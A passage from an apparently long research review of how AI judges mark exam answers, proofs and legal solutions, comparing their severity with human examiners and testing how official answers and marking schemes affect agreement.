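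The finding that criteria are redundant rests on little evidence. Three of the 12 questions were essays with no published answer, so once Lin removed the criteria, the judges had only the question to mark against. Six of the other nine asked for short answers. The candidates' scores differed enough on only five questions to show whether a judge could still tell the candidates apart, and the judges marked each version only once.

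### Why an official answer helps

A judge without an official answer has to solve a problem before it can mark a response. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the judge can't solve the problem. Analysts with finance degrees labelled 1,200 responses to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance as correct or incorrect. Five AI judges then marked the responses on which the analysts had reached a clear verdict.

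Without a reference answer, GPT-4o's agreement with the analysts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.21 on questions it had got wrong. A human-written reference raised the first figure to 0.59 and the second to 0.67. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference, agreement on the questions it had got wrong stayed low, at 0.24.

With a correct reference, the judge only has to compare two answers, which a weaker model can also do. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, agreed with the analysts more closely with human-written references than GPT-4o did with model-written ones. This fits Lin's result that the official answer mattered most on questions the judges could not solve themselves.

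The reference also has to be right. Krumdick and colleagues rewrote some references to be subtly wrong. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.69 with correct human references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the wrong ones. In practice, 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench were wrong or inconsistent. Judges given the same wrong key could agree closely with one another while rejecting correct answers.

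The analysts marked a whole response incorrect if any part was wrong, so the study cannot show whether a reference helps judges agree on how much credit a partly correct answer deserves.

Competition mathematics is a better test of that. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had experts score 435 AI-written proofs from 0 to 7. Average scores ranged from 1.26 to 3.09 across competitions, so the typical proof was far from complete. Six judges then marked proofs under four conditions: with a reference solution, with a marking scheme that listed the points for each step, with both, or with neither. The table shows how far each judge's average was above or below the experts', in points out of 7.

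| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

The criteria in the marking scheme reduced leniency more than the reference solution did, the opposite of what Lin found. On average, the six judges were 1.70 points too lenient with neither document, 1.31 points with the reference solution alone and 0.22 points with the marking scheme alone. The type of question probably explains the difference. A short official answer already lists most of what earns marks. A reference proof shows one complete route, but not how many marks half of that route, or half of a different one, is worth. With neither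 document, o3 overscored proofs that the experts had given 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points.

The marking scheme also brought most of the judges closer together, but it did not make them interchangeable. GPT-4o was the oldest and weakest of the six judges. Among the other five, the gap between the most lenient and the most severe shrank from 1.66 points with neither document to 0.77 with both, which is still 11% of full marks. With GPT-4o included, the gap grew from 1.69 points to 1.83. Lin tested no judge as weak as GPT-4o and leaves open how capable a model must be to apply a key reliably.

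The wording of the instructions also affected how severely the judges marked. When Ma and colleagues told three judges that had both documents to follow the marking scheme strictly instead of flexibly, the judges' average marks fell by 0.3 to 0.4 points.

The results may also overstate how much a marking scheme helps, because the experts had marked with the same schemes. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme for the same problems, its marks matched the experts' less well.

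### Few partly right answers and no human marks

The judges had much less room to differ on Lin's answers than on these proofs. Lin's candidates earned about 87% of full marks on average. If partly correct answers earn half marks (c = 0.5 in the formula f + c·h), that average means at most 26% of the answers were partly correct, and fewer if any were wholly wrong. With h at 0.26, two judges whose c differed by 0.1 would give averages 2.6 points apart, which is close to the gap between Luna and Opus 5. If 70% of the answers had been partly correct, the same two judges would have been 7 points apart. Lin's small differences could therefore occur even if the judges differ noticeably in how they treat partly correct answers.

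How much judges differ also depends on which judges are compared. Lin's 12 judges are four models from two families, each at three levels of effort. On a typical answer, the cheap judges differed by 2.1 points within a family and by 3.9 points across families. The essay audit compared 12 different models from four companies, and its most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, belongs to a family that Lin did not test.

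No human examiner marked Lin's answers. The judges agreed with one another and scored the blank sheet and the official answers correctly, but nobody knows whether an examiner would have given the same marks to the answers in between. Agreement between judges is weak evidence that an examiner would have. According to *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the wording of rubrics made AI judges agree more with one another but no more with people.

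The lack of human marks matters most for the essay questions. All six candidates' essays scored within 4 points of one another, whether the judges had detailed criteria or none. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may not have been able to tell good writing from average writing.

### The same criteria, applied with different strictness

An answer key can make judges agree only if they follow it. Gonzalez and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2 Pro, the judge that came closest to the experts in their study of university proofs. They gave it two rubrics for each problem. The expert rubric accepted any sound proof, including steps a specialist would consider obvious. The course rubric penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under the expert rubric and 0.67 under the course rubric, with mean absolute errors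 of 0.13 and 0.14.

The evidence does not fully support Gonzalez and colleagues' conclusion that the model's own sense of mathematical correctness largely overrides such instructions. The experts marked only under the expert rubric, so it is unknown how much a faithful marker's scores would have changed under the other rubric. The stricter rules also had some effect on the AI judges, whose average score for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs, for example, fell from 0.957 to 0.926.

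The training experiments of Liu and colleagues provide clearer evidence that judges apply the same criteria with different strictness. In the motilin example, the rubric named the hormone, so neither judge had to work out the answer, yet they penalised the same omission differently. In four training runs, two judges rated 25,600 responses against shared rubrics. Their ratings differed by more than a set threshold on about 6,500 responses, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating on all but about 25 of these.

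These differences affected the models trained on the scores. Liu and colleagues trained copies of one small model using the same rubrics but five different judges. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, the trained copies scored between 29.6% and 33.9%, compared with 25.7% before training. One judge marked all the copies on this test, so the range in their scores reflects what they had learned.

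A supporter of Lin's view could reply that these judges gave one overall rating, and that yes/no criteria with fixed points would have left them less discretion. But an answer can half meet a criterion, for example by naming a cause without explaining how it works, and each judge must then choose "yes" or "no". The formula f + c·h applies to half-met criteria as it does to partly correct answers in pass/fail marking.

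*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured how often two judges reach the same verdict on such criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each checked the reports of three AI research systems against 931 yes/no criteria, giving 2,793 pairs of verdicts. The criteria came from a benchmark of open-ended research questions, whose designers had weighted each criterion from 1 to 3 by importance.

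| Weight of the criterion | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nice to have) | 74.2% | 0.477 |
| 2 (supporting point) | 80.9% | 0.566 |
| 3 (core finding) | 80.8% | 0.532 |
| All criteria | 78.5% | 0.532 |

The judges disagreed most on the minor criteria, but they also disagreed on the core findings about one time in five. The type of criterion also seemed to affect agreement. The judges disagreed on 28% of the criteria that required critical analysis and about 15% of those that required a list, although Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the criteria by keywords and the list group had only 27 verdicts.

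In 452 of the 600 disagreements, Gemini accepted a criterion that Sonnet rejected. In the other 148, Sonnet accepted and Gemini rejected. The difference of 304 is 10.9% of all verdicts. After weighting, Gemini's average score was 10.3 points higher than Sonnet's, and the gap ranged from 3.9 points for one research system to 15.1 for another. So even with yes/no criteria, the average gap was larger than the 7 points between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 on instruction following. This does not refute Lin's narrower claim about official answers, because the judges had criteria but no reference report to compare with.

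Some rubrics try to handle partial credit with a separate yes/no criterion. In a university chemistry exam that Rao and Callison-Burch also used, students earned two points for fully explaining how potential energy relates to ionization energy and one for a partial explanation. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human graders on the partial criterion for only 5 of 32 students, a kappa of −0.385, compared with a kappa of 0.932 on a criterion about the charge an electron experiences.

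The low figure may come partly from an overlap between two of the rubric's criteria, which give one point for a partial explanation and two for a full one. The graders seem to have given the single point only to students who missed the two points, since no student's total exceeded the maximum available without the single point. The judge considered each criterion separately, and a full explanation contains a partial one, so it could award both. A human marker would probably see that the two criteria exclude each other, but a judge that considers them one at a time needs an explicit instruction.

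Judges match people more often when partial verdicts are not an option. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), another benchmark of AI-written research reports, agreement between judges and human annotators was 0.72 to 0.76 with yes/no verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 when a criterion could also be partly met. The measure is macro F1, which averages the judge's scores for each possible verdict. Part of the drop comes from adding a third option, because random guessing among equally common verdicts would score about 0.50 with two options and 0.33 with three. As with exact agreement, a high value does not rule out a level shift.

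### An experiment that could decide

The evidence for the two views comes from different conditions. Lin's judges could reason before marking, had official answers for most questions and saw mostly good responses. The judges in the essay audit had to mark without written reasoning, had no official answers and saw essays that varied widely in quality. Any of these differences could explain why the choice of judge had almost no effect in one study and a very large effect in the other. A decisive experiment would keep the judges and the responses the same and change only the key.

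The models from the essay audit that are still available would suit this because they have shown large differences in severity. They would mark responses to exam questions of the kind Lin used, all with official answers. At least half of the responses should be partly right, and researchers could collect these from pupils or weaker models. Each judge would mark every response four times: with the official answer, with the criteria, with both and with neither. Two human examiners would independently mark the same responses using both the official answer and the criteria. Their marks would serve as a standard and show how much people differ when they share a key.

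The signed mean difference between judges on partly right responses can test Lin's view. If Lin is right, the official answer alone should bring the judges within 2 or 3 points of each other out of 100, even on these responses. If severity is a trait of the judge, gaps of 10 points or more should remain on partly right responses but nearly disappear on fully right and wholly wrong ones. About 400 partly right responses would be enough to tell these outcomes apart. If the difference between two judges' marks has a standard deviation of 25 points, its average over 400 responses has a standard error of 1.25 points.

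The proof-marking results of Ma and colleagues suggest an outcome between the two, in which a detailed key roughly halves the gap between capable judges. But the experts and judges in that study used the same marking schemes, and the problems were harder than school exam problems.

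## The view that human markers leave no single standard to match

The experiment proposed above would use two human examiners' marks as the standard. That works only if the examiners agree, and they often disagree on incomplete answers. Some researchers conclude that AI judges sometimes disagree over marks that have no right answer. If qualified people give the same incomplete answer different amounts of partial credit, no single value of c in the formula f + c·h is correct, and a judge that differs from one examiner may match another.

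### One bar-exam answer, marked 1, 7 and 8

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three Thai bar examiners and 26 AI judges mark the same 15 answers from a mock exam. Every marker had the question, an official answer and the Bar Council's grading regulation. The examiners did not practise on shared answers first.

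One question concerned a company that had replaced its directors and registered the change, but the government gazette had not yet published it. In part (a), two former directors bought 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. In part (b), two of the new directors bought refrigerators and the company refused delivery. Candidates had to say whether each seller had a claim against the company. The official answer to both parts is yes, and each part is worth 5 points. In part (a), the claim rests on Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, which protects outsiders who deal with a company in good faith.

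One candidate reached both conclusions. The candidate argued that outsiders could not have known about the change before its publication, so the law protected the seller, but never named Section 1023/1. For a correct conclusion, the regulation sets the mark by the quality of the reasoning, and it does not say how much a missing section lowers that quality. The markers read it in three ways:

| Marker | Mark out of 10 | Category of reasoning | View of the missing section |
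|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | Unusable (0–1) | The section decides the case, so the answer earns minimal credit |
| Examiners B and C | 7 and 8 | Good (7–8) | The conclusions are right and the idea is there without the number |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5, 6 and 5.5 | Acceptable (5–6) | The omission lowers the reasoning by one category |

Examiner A also gave marks of 1 and 2 to two other answers to this question that B and C marked between 6 and 7. These three answers account for most of the examiners' disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on the same scale as kappa, but for any number of markers. Over all 15 answers, alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the three AI judges in the table. On the ten answers to the other two questions, it was 0.75 for both groups. These figures are rough because there are so few answers, and the 95%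 interval for the examiners' 0.36 runs from −0.09 to 0.71.

The official answer did help the judges agree, as Lin's view predicts. Without it, the three AI judges' alpha fell from 0.77 to 0.47. But even when the official answer names the decisive section, judges must still decide how much credit to give an answer that omits it.

Most of the 26 AI judges agreed with examiners B and C, and 22 of them averaged 5 or more on the three disputed answers. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, came close to examiner A, but even it gave one of the three a 5.5. An evaluator who chose the judge that best matched the examiners' average would therefore adopt the majority's reading. That majority is two people against one, and nobody knows how a larger group of Thai examiners would split. Examiner B, whose model answer was the official one for this question, gave the disputed answer a 7.

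It is doubtful that the mark of 1 is consistent with the regulation, although Akarajaradwong and colleagues regard both human readings as consistent with it. The regulation also tells markers to score each issue separately when a question has several, and the missing section matters only in part (a). Even if part (a) earned nothing, good reasoning in part (b) would earn 3.5 to 4 of its 5 points. The strict reading would therefore give a mark of about 4, unless examiner A also found fault with part (b), and A mentions no such fault in the published comment. Nearly half of the gap between A and the other two examiners may come from a misapplied rule.

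The markers may also have misread the answer. Examiner A and all three AI judges describe it as relying on Section 1023, but the published translation cites only Section 66, on a company's purposes. The other possibility is that the translation is incomplete.

### Six judges and five reviewers in German law

A larger study of legal marking found wide disagreement on ordinary answers too. For *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) collected 45 solutions to 15 German law cases. People wrote 15 solutions unaided and 15 with AI help, and AI models wrote the other 15. Three reviewers from a group of five marked each solution out of 100 without knowing who had written it. They used a reference solution and a ten-part rubric. The highest and lowest of the three marks were 23.9 points apart on average, and the pass mark was 50.

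Nagl and colleagues compare this spread with a 2024 study by Hufeld, in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' law exams. The highest and lowest grades for an exam were 6.47 points apart on average, on the German scale from 0 to 18. The figure for the five reviewers, converted to that scale, is 5.2. But Hufeld had far more markers, which widens the gap. For normally distributed marks, it averages 1.7 standard deviations with three markers and 3.9 with 23. The standard deviation would then be about 3.1 grade points among the reviewers and 1.7 among Hufeld's graders, so the reviewers probably disagreed considerably more. The reviewers were at about the level of the first state law exam, and some of their spread may reflect inexperience.

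Six AI judges marked the same solutions with the same rubric. To find out whether a judge could replace a reviewer, Nagl and colleagues used a test that Calderon and colleagues published in 2025. It works as follows:

1. Set one reviewer aside and take the solutions that this reviewer marked.
2. For each solution, check whether the judge's mark or the absent reviewer's mark is closer to the marks of the other two reviewers. A tie counts for both.
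3. Compare how often each was closer. Because a judge is cheaper than a person, it may do slightly worse. It wins if its share is reliably higher than the reviewer's share minus 15 percentage points.
4. Repeat this for every reviewer, with a correction for running several tests.

The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the reviewers. The table shows the results and how many points out of 100 each judge's average was above or below the reviewers'.

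| Judge | Difference, human-written | Difference, AI-written | Wins out of 5, human-written | Wins out of 5, AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | −0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −2.1 | +1.4 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.6 | +6.9 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +2.1 | +5.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.8 | +18.2 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | +8.7 | +16.7 | 0 | 0 |

Two judges passed the test on the human-written solutions (including those written with AI help), and none passed on the AI-written ones. With five reviewers, though, one win can decide whether a judge passes. A judge that could beat only 40% of all potential reviewers would still beat at least three of five chosen at random 32% of the time. With 50 reviewers, it would beat at least half only about 10% of the time.

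Each reviewer had also marked too few solutions, between 7 and 21 of each kind, where Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100. Opus 4.7 earned a win for being closer than one reviewer on 58% of 19 solutions, but GPT-5.4-mini did not earn one for being closer than another on 57% of 14. Leaving out two solutions that Opus had failed to mark raised GPT-5.4-mini's wins from three to four. When Nagl and colleagues recalculated GPT-5.4-mini's result on random resamples of the solutions, the 95% interval for the share of reviewers beaten ran from 0.15 to 0.95. They call the two passes promising but not established.

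Even a clear pass would mean only that the judge's marks are roughly as close to other reviewers' marks as a reviewer's are, which is easier to achieve when the reviewers disagree more. A judge can also be somewhat lenient and still do well on the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro won against two reviewers even though its marks for human-written solutions were 6.8 points too high on average.

### Yes/no criteria, a chat exam and business ideas

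Experts still disagree when they only have to tick off criteria, though less. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), professionals wrote questions in law and finance, each with 10 to 30 objective yes/no criteria that had to cover one point each. Two experts and several AI judges then checked two models' responses to 101 questions against these criteria. The experts' agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.589. Average agreement with the two experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.603 for o4-mini, but only 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

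In a separate check, independent experts endorsed 93.9% of the criteria. This figure is not directly comparable with kappa because it is not corrected for chance, but together the two suggest that experts can accept a criterion and still disagree on whether a response meets it. The results support using GPT-4.1 or o4-mini as one more marker, though kappa does not measure whether their scores are at the right level.

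*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) traces such disagreement to its causes in a small study. An AI system examined students in a typed conversation and graded them on a four-level scale. After the course, the two researchers independently regraded ten conversations without seeing the AI's grades. They agreed on six, differed by one level on three, and on the last, one gave the top grade and the other the second lowest.

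Part of the disagreement between the two researchers came from how they combined the grades for the parts of a conversation. The stated policy was to use the weakest part's grade, but they had sometimes averaged instead. Applying one method throughout halved the disagreement. The rest came from how strictly each researcher credited knowledge as "unprompted", meaning that the student offered it before the examiner hinted at it. The researcher who had written the rubric was stricter. Two AI judges that regraded the same ten conversations agreed with each other on seven. Ten conversations is a very small sample, and Challen and Zilles had chosen one with more disagreement than usual.

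None of this shows that markers hold stable standards, because careless marking would also produce disagreement. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence. Experts in three fields rated about 300 product ideas on six qualities, using a rubric that described every score. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was often near zero and sometimes negative. Among the language technology experts, alpha was −0.23 for how well an idea met a real need.

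The researchers then gave AI judges up to nine earlier ratings as examples. The judges usually predicted an expert's ratings better when the examples came from that expert than when they came from colleagues. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, the alpha between predicted and actual ratings of need rose from 0.19 to 0.40. If the experts had rated at random, their past ratings would not have helped. One expert rated a system for customising medical records 2 out of 5 for innovation. The judge with that expert's past ratings also gave 2, while the judge with other experts' ratings gave 4. Both judges described the idea in much the same way but applied different standards for novelty.

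These personal standards may be little more than differences in severity, since a judge could improve its predictions just by learning that an expert rates low. Hirota and colleagues also report that experts agreed better on which ideas were above average than on exact scores. They measured agreement on above-average ideas by the overlap between two experts' selections, without correcting for chance. Two people who each picked half of the ideas at random would overlap by about a third, and some of the reported overlaps are barely higher.

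### Where markers agree and judges still differ

People who train on a tight rubric can agree closely. In the essay audit, the trained raters did so while the AI judges differed widely, so human disagreement cannot explain every gap between judges. A defender of the view could say that training only teaches raters a shared convention about partial credit. That may be true, but once raters share a convention, a judge that departs from it is wrong by that standard.

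The Thai study supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. On the 12 answers that were not in dispute, the three examiners' averages lay between 5.50 and 6.25 out of 10. The averages of the 25 AI judges with a published figure ranged from 4.71 to 7.41. The standard deviation of the judges' averages was about 1.7 times that of the examiners' averages. This measure allows for the larger number of judges, but three examiners are too few to make the ratio precise. On the disputed answers, the examiners varied more than the judges.

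In the German study, Gemini 3.1 Pro was more lenient than the reviewers by 6.8 points on human-written solutions and by 18.2 points on AI-written ones. A principled view about incomplete answers should not depend on who wrote them. The two sets of solutions also differ in content, so the gap does not prove favouritism, but a bias towards the style of AI-written text explains it more naturally than a difference of legal opinion.

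Some judge errors clearly break a written rule. Under the chat exam's rubric, students who produce facts only when asked for each one can't get the top grade. Challen and Zilles had an AI model play such a student, and the exam system gave it the top grade. A judge that later regraded the whole conversation lowered the grade by two levels.

### Vague rules, errors and real differences of values

Two markers can disagree for three reasons, and each needs a different remedy. The rubric may be vague, like the Thai regulation on missing sections, and then someone has to write the missing rule. A marker may have made an error, such as averaging grades when the policy is to take the weakest, and should correct the mark. Or the markers may hold different values. One lawyer may think naming the right provision is the core of legal work, while another cares more about sound reasoning. Checking the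 marks again won't settle that disagreement, so an exam board has to choose a rule or report marks under both views.

One round of marking cannot tell these apart, and none of the studies in this section reports human markers marking the same answers twice. Repeated marking would separate passing errors from stable views. Several markers would mark the same answers independently, then mark them again some weeks later without seeing their earlier marks. If v² is the variance of the markers' stable views of particular answers and e² is the variance of passing errors, then, once steady differences in severity are removed,

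variance of the difference between two markers = 2(v² + e²)

variance of the difference between one marker's two attempts = 2e²

Suppose these differences have standard deviations of 20 and 12 points out of 100. Then e² is 144/2 = 72 and v² is (400 − 144)/2 = 128. The standard deviation would be about 8.5 points for passing errors and about 11.3 points for stable views.

An examiner who misunderstands a rule will probably do so both times, so a stable view can still be mistaken. The markers should therefore give a mark and a reason for each part of an answer, and a third person should check the reasons against the rubric and the text. In the Thai case, this would show whether examiner A meant to give part (b) almost nothing.

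To find out whether the markers disagree because the rubric is vague or because their values differ, each marker would then privately write down the rule they think the rubric should contain, for example that an answer should lose at most 2 of the 5 points for leaving out the decisive section. If they propose similar rules, the rubric was merely vague, but if they propose different rules and still defend them after reading one another's reasons, their values differ. Imposing a clearer rule would not reveal the cause, because conscientious markers would follow the rule whether or not they agreed with it.

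The AI judges would mark the same answers before and after the clarification. If human markers converge under the new rule and a judge still scores 10 points above them, the gap comes from how strictly the judge marks or from its errors. The Thai study would be a good place to start, because its researchers have published all 50 answers to the disputed question and only examiner B has marked the full set.

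## Whether judges differ mainly over partly correct answers

The gaps between AI judges could arise because judges agree on answers that are clearly right or clearly wrong and differ over the rest. All three views allow for this explanation, and the formula f + c·h assumes it. To test the assumption, researchers need marks from someone other than the judges, so they can sort the answers by quality and compare the judges at each level. Most studies instead compare each judge with human markers over all answers at once, which shows how often a judge disagrees with the markers but not which answers two judges mark differently.

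### From a flaw to a mark

A judge that finds a flaw still has to decide what it costs, and judges can disagree about this in at least four ways.

Judges may disagree about how much damage an error does. Gonzalez and colleagues gave their experts a template that bases the mark on how much of the proof an error affects. A proof with an isolated mistake gets 0.75, one with a medium-sized mistake that affects other parts gets 0.5, and one with a large early mistake that invalidates the rest gets 0.25. Two judges who find the same mistake can therefore differ by half the scale if one thinks it is isolated and the other thinks it invalidates the rest.

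Judges may also disagree about how to mark the steps that follow an error. Under a rule called error carried forward, a student who gets a wrong value and then uses it correctly loses marks only for the original error. Under a stricter rule, the student earns no marks for anything after the error. The earlier the error comes, the more the marks under the two rules differ.

A gap in rigour raises a different problem, because every line of the answer may be true. A student might check a pattern for three cases and assume it continues. One judge may treat this as a small omission, and another may decide the student has proved nothing.

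Finally, judges may differ in whether they reward a sensible approach that leads nowhere, and some may even reward work that only looks sensible. Gonzalez and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave slightly higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting (correlations of 0.17 and 0.16), while GPT-5.2 Pro did not. These correlations are small and are not adjusted for proof quality, and better proofs may contain more notation.

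### One solution, marked 5 and 10

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of real high-school exam answers, includes a student's answer that shows the combined effect of these decisions. The problem defines a sequence whose first term is t. Each later term is one more than three times the sum of all the terms before it. Students had to find the value of t that makes the sequence geometric, meaning that each term is the same multiple of the one before, and then add up a related sequence.

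The student worked out the second and third terms, 3t + 1 and 12t + 4, and required the first three terms to have a common ratio. This gives t = 1 or t = −1/3. The student rejected t = −1/3 because it makes the second term zero, and kept t = 1, which is correct. But the student never showed that the ratio stays the same after the third term. In the second part, which required adding up terms of the form 4^(n−1) + n, the student left out the first power of 4 and miscounted the others. The resulting formula gives 0 for n = 1, but the correct sum is 2.

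The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, identified both flaws. It deducted 1 of 7 points for the missing proof and 3 of 7 for the wrong sum, so the answer scored 10 out of 14. The human expert gave the same answer a 5.

A strict judge could reach the expert's total by giving 3 points for the first part and 2 for the second. It would treat t = 1 as a well-supported guess, worth less than half the points on a task that asks for a proof. In the second part, it would give points for the correct general terms but none for a sum calculated with a term missing. The strict and lenient judges would agree on every mathematical fact in the answer, but their marks would differ by 36% of the scale.

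### Four judges and 224 exam answers

Mao and colleagues collected 16 student answers to each of 14 problems on topics such as trigonometry, sequences and derivatives. Experts, and then four AI judges, marked the 224 answers using a reference solution that showed how many points a student had earned by each step. Mao and colleagues also had a range of small AI models write 224 answers to the same problems as if they were students, and the experts and AI judges marked these in the same way.

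| Judge | Same mark as the expert, student answers | Off by 2 points or more, student answers | Same mark as the expert, AI answers | Off by 2 points or more, AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 57.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 67.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 37.4% | 43.4% |

A second human marker re-marked 50 of the student answers without seeing the first marks. The two markers gave the same mark 82% of the time and never differed by 2 points or more. In this exam, unlike in the Thai bar exam, disagreement between humans cannot explain why the AI judges' marks so often differed from the human marks.

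The table compares judges with experts, but it also sets a lower limit on how often two judges differed. DeepSeek was at least 2 points away from the experts' marks on 48.7% of the student answers, and Gemini on 28.7%. So on at least 20% of the answers, DeepSeek was that far off and Gemini was not, and their marks must have differed. The gap between their average scores is unknown because Mao and colleagues report no signed differences.

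They also don't break the errors down by the expert's mark, but their figures can be used for a rough check. Ninety-seven of the 224 students earned a middling mark, between about a fifth and four fifths of the points. Gemini's mark differed from the expert's on about 140 answers. Even if it had differed on every middling answer, more than 40 of the differences would have been on stronger or weaker ones. Some of those answers were probably still partly correct, such as one worth 13 points out of 14, so the figures don't refute the claim that judges differ mainly over partly correct answers. They do show that the differences aren't limited to answers that are about half right.

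The kind of flaw in partly correct answers must matter, as well as how many there are. Experts placed 100 AI-written answers in the middle band, about as many as the 97 student answers. If the share of partly correct answers (h in the formula) determined how far judges stray, the two sets should have been about equally hard to mark. Yet Gemini's rate of large errors fell from 28.7% on the student answers to 12.8% on the AI-written ones, and only DeepSeek did nearly as badly on both sets.

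Mao and colleagues' explanation is that AI models' mistakes form many tight clusters of similar errors, with steps that another language model can predict fairly well, while students' mistakes are less alike and harder to predict. The measurements support both descriptions, but they compare the two sets of answers only as wholes, so they do not show that the least predictable answers are the ones judges get wrong.

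### Errors that the judge noticed and forgave

Mao and colleagues examined why Gemini's score differed from the expert's by at least 2 points on 64 student answers. An AI model labeled each answer with a reason for the difference, and experts corrected the labels.

| Source of the disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| Cost of an error, including credit for later steps | 26 |
| Gaps in logical rigour | 20 |
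| Skipped steps or unusual presentation | 18 |

A fourth category, for valid methods that differed from the reference solution, had no cases. The breakdown covers one judge, and it cannot show how often that judge was too harsh, because the instructions to the labelling model describe all three categories in the table as cases where the human was strict and the judge was lenient.

In two of the four cases that Mao and colleagues present in full, Gemini identified the decisive error but still gave far too many marks. One is the sequence problem above. In the other, a student simplifying a trigonometric function replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x, so everything after the second line concerned the wrong function. The expert gave 2 points out of 14. Gemini called the slip a major error but gave 11 points, crediting the later steps under the carried-forward rule. It also remarked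 that the wrong function had the same minimum as the right one on the interval in question.

In the other two cases, Gemini gave credit for work that the student had not written down. One student wrote that all three sides of a triangle were equal "by the Law of Cosines" but showed no algebra. Gemini treated the algebra as implied and gave full marks, while the expert gave 9 out of 14. Another student handed in a fragment of a derivation. Gemini accepted it as an efficient alternative method and gave it 7 points, while the expert gave it 1.

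The judges' instructions may have encouraged Gemini to overlook skipped steps, because they required judges to credit correct reasoning even where the presentation could be better. But they also made the points in the reference solution cumulative, so a mark of 3 means every step up to that point is right. Under that rule, an answer earns no further points after an error in its second line, so the trigonometry answer could not have earned 11.

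When Mao and colleagues told Gemini to verify each step before scoring, the share of large scoring errors rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. They also rewrote 72 badly marked answers in textbook style without changing the content, and the scores for 64 of them were still at least 2 points off, so untidy presentation was not the main cause. On these answers, Gemini seems to struggle more with deciding how many points to deduct for an error than with finding it.

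### Credit for proofs that earn none

A judge that is generous with partly correct answers may be generous with worthless ones too. *REFGRADER* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark two sets of AI-written proofs. The first set contained solutions to problems from the 2025 International and US mathematical olympiads, and human judges had marked each solution from 0 to 7 for the website MathArena. The second contained 90 solutions that Gemini 2.5 Pro itself had written to older olympiad problems.

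On both sets, the judge gave too much credit to proofs that deserved between 0 and 4 points, and it almost never gave fewer than 3. It was much closer to the human marks on proofs that deserved 5 or more. On the MathArena set, its marks correlated with the human marks at 0.67, but they were off by an average of 2.32 points. Giving every proof the average human mark would have been more accurate, with an average error of 1.87.

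The limits of the scale explain part of this pattern. Marks cannot go below 0 or above 7, so a judge that made purely random errors would look lenient at the bottom and harsh at the top. But random errors would not lift nearly every worthless proof to 3 points. The judge would probably have looked worse on the full MathArena collection, because Mahdavi and colleagues kept only about one in seven of the proofs that human judges had marked 0.

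Giving the judge a reference solution alone barely reduced its average error, from 2.32 points to 2.27. When the judge also drew up a marking scheme from the reference solution, the error fell to between 1.26 and 1.50 points, depending on the type of scheme, and the judge became much better at telling worthless proofs from partly correct ones. A marking scheme also helped more than a reference solution in the proof-marking study by Ma and colleagues.

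Gonzalez and colleagues' study of university proofs has an even clearer case of credit for nothing. When an AI model failed to return a proof, the judges received only the problem statement and an error message. The experts gave these responses 0, but GPT-5.2 Pro, the judge closest to the experts overall, repeatedly gave them 0.25 or 0.5 and explained that they at least restated the problem. Judges in that study gave the score before the explanation, so the explanation may not be the real reason. Lin's judges, by contrast, gave a blank answer sheet 0 every time.

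These results cast doubt on one assumption behind f + c·h, that every judge gives a wholly wrong answer zero points. If one judge gives such answers a few points and another gives none, the judges' average scores will differ even on a test with no partly correct answers.

### Forty-seven answers that divided the judges

Vaugrante and Hagendorff directly compared 60 judge designs, which combined ten models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each design marked the same 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam as correct or incorrect. All 60 agreed on 429 answers, and at least 90% agreed on another 124, which left 47 ambiguous answers.

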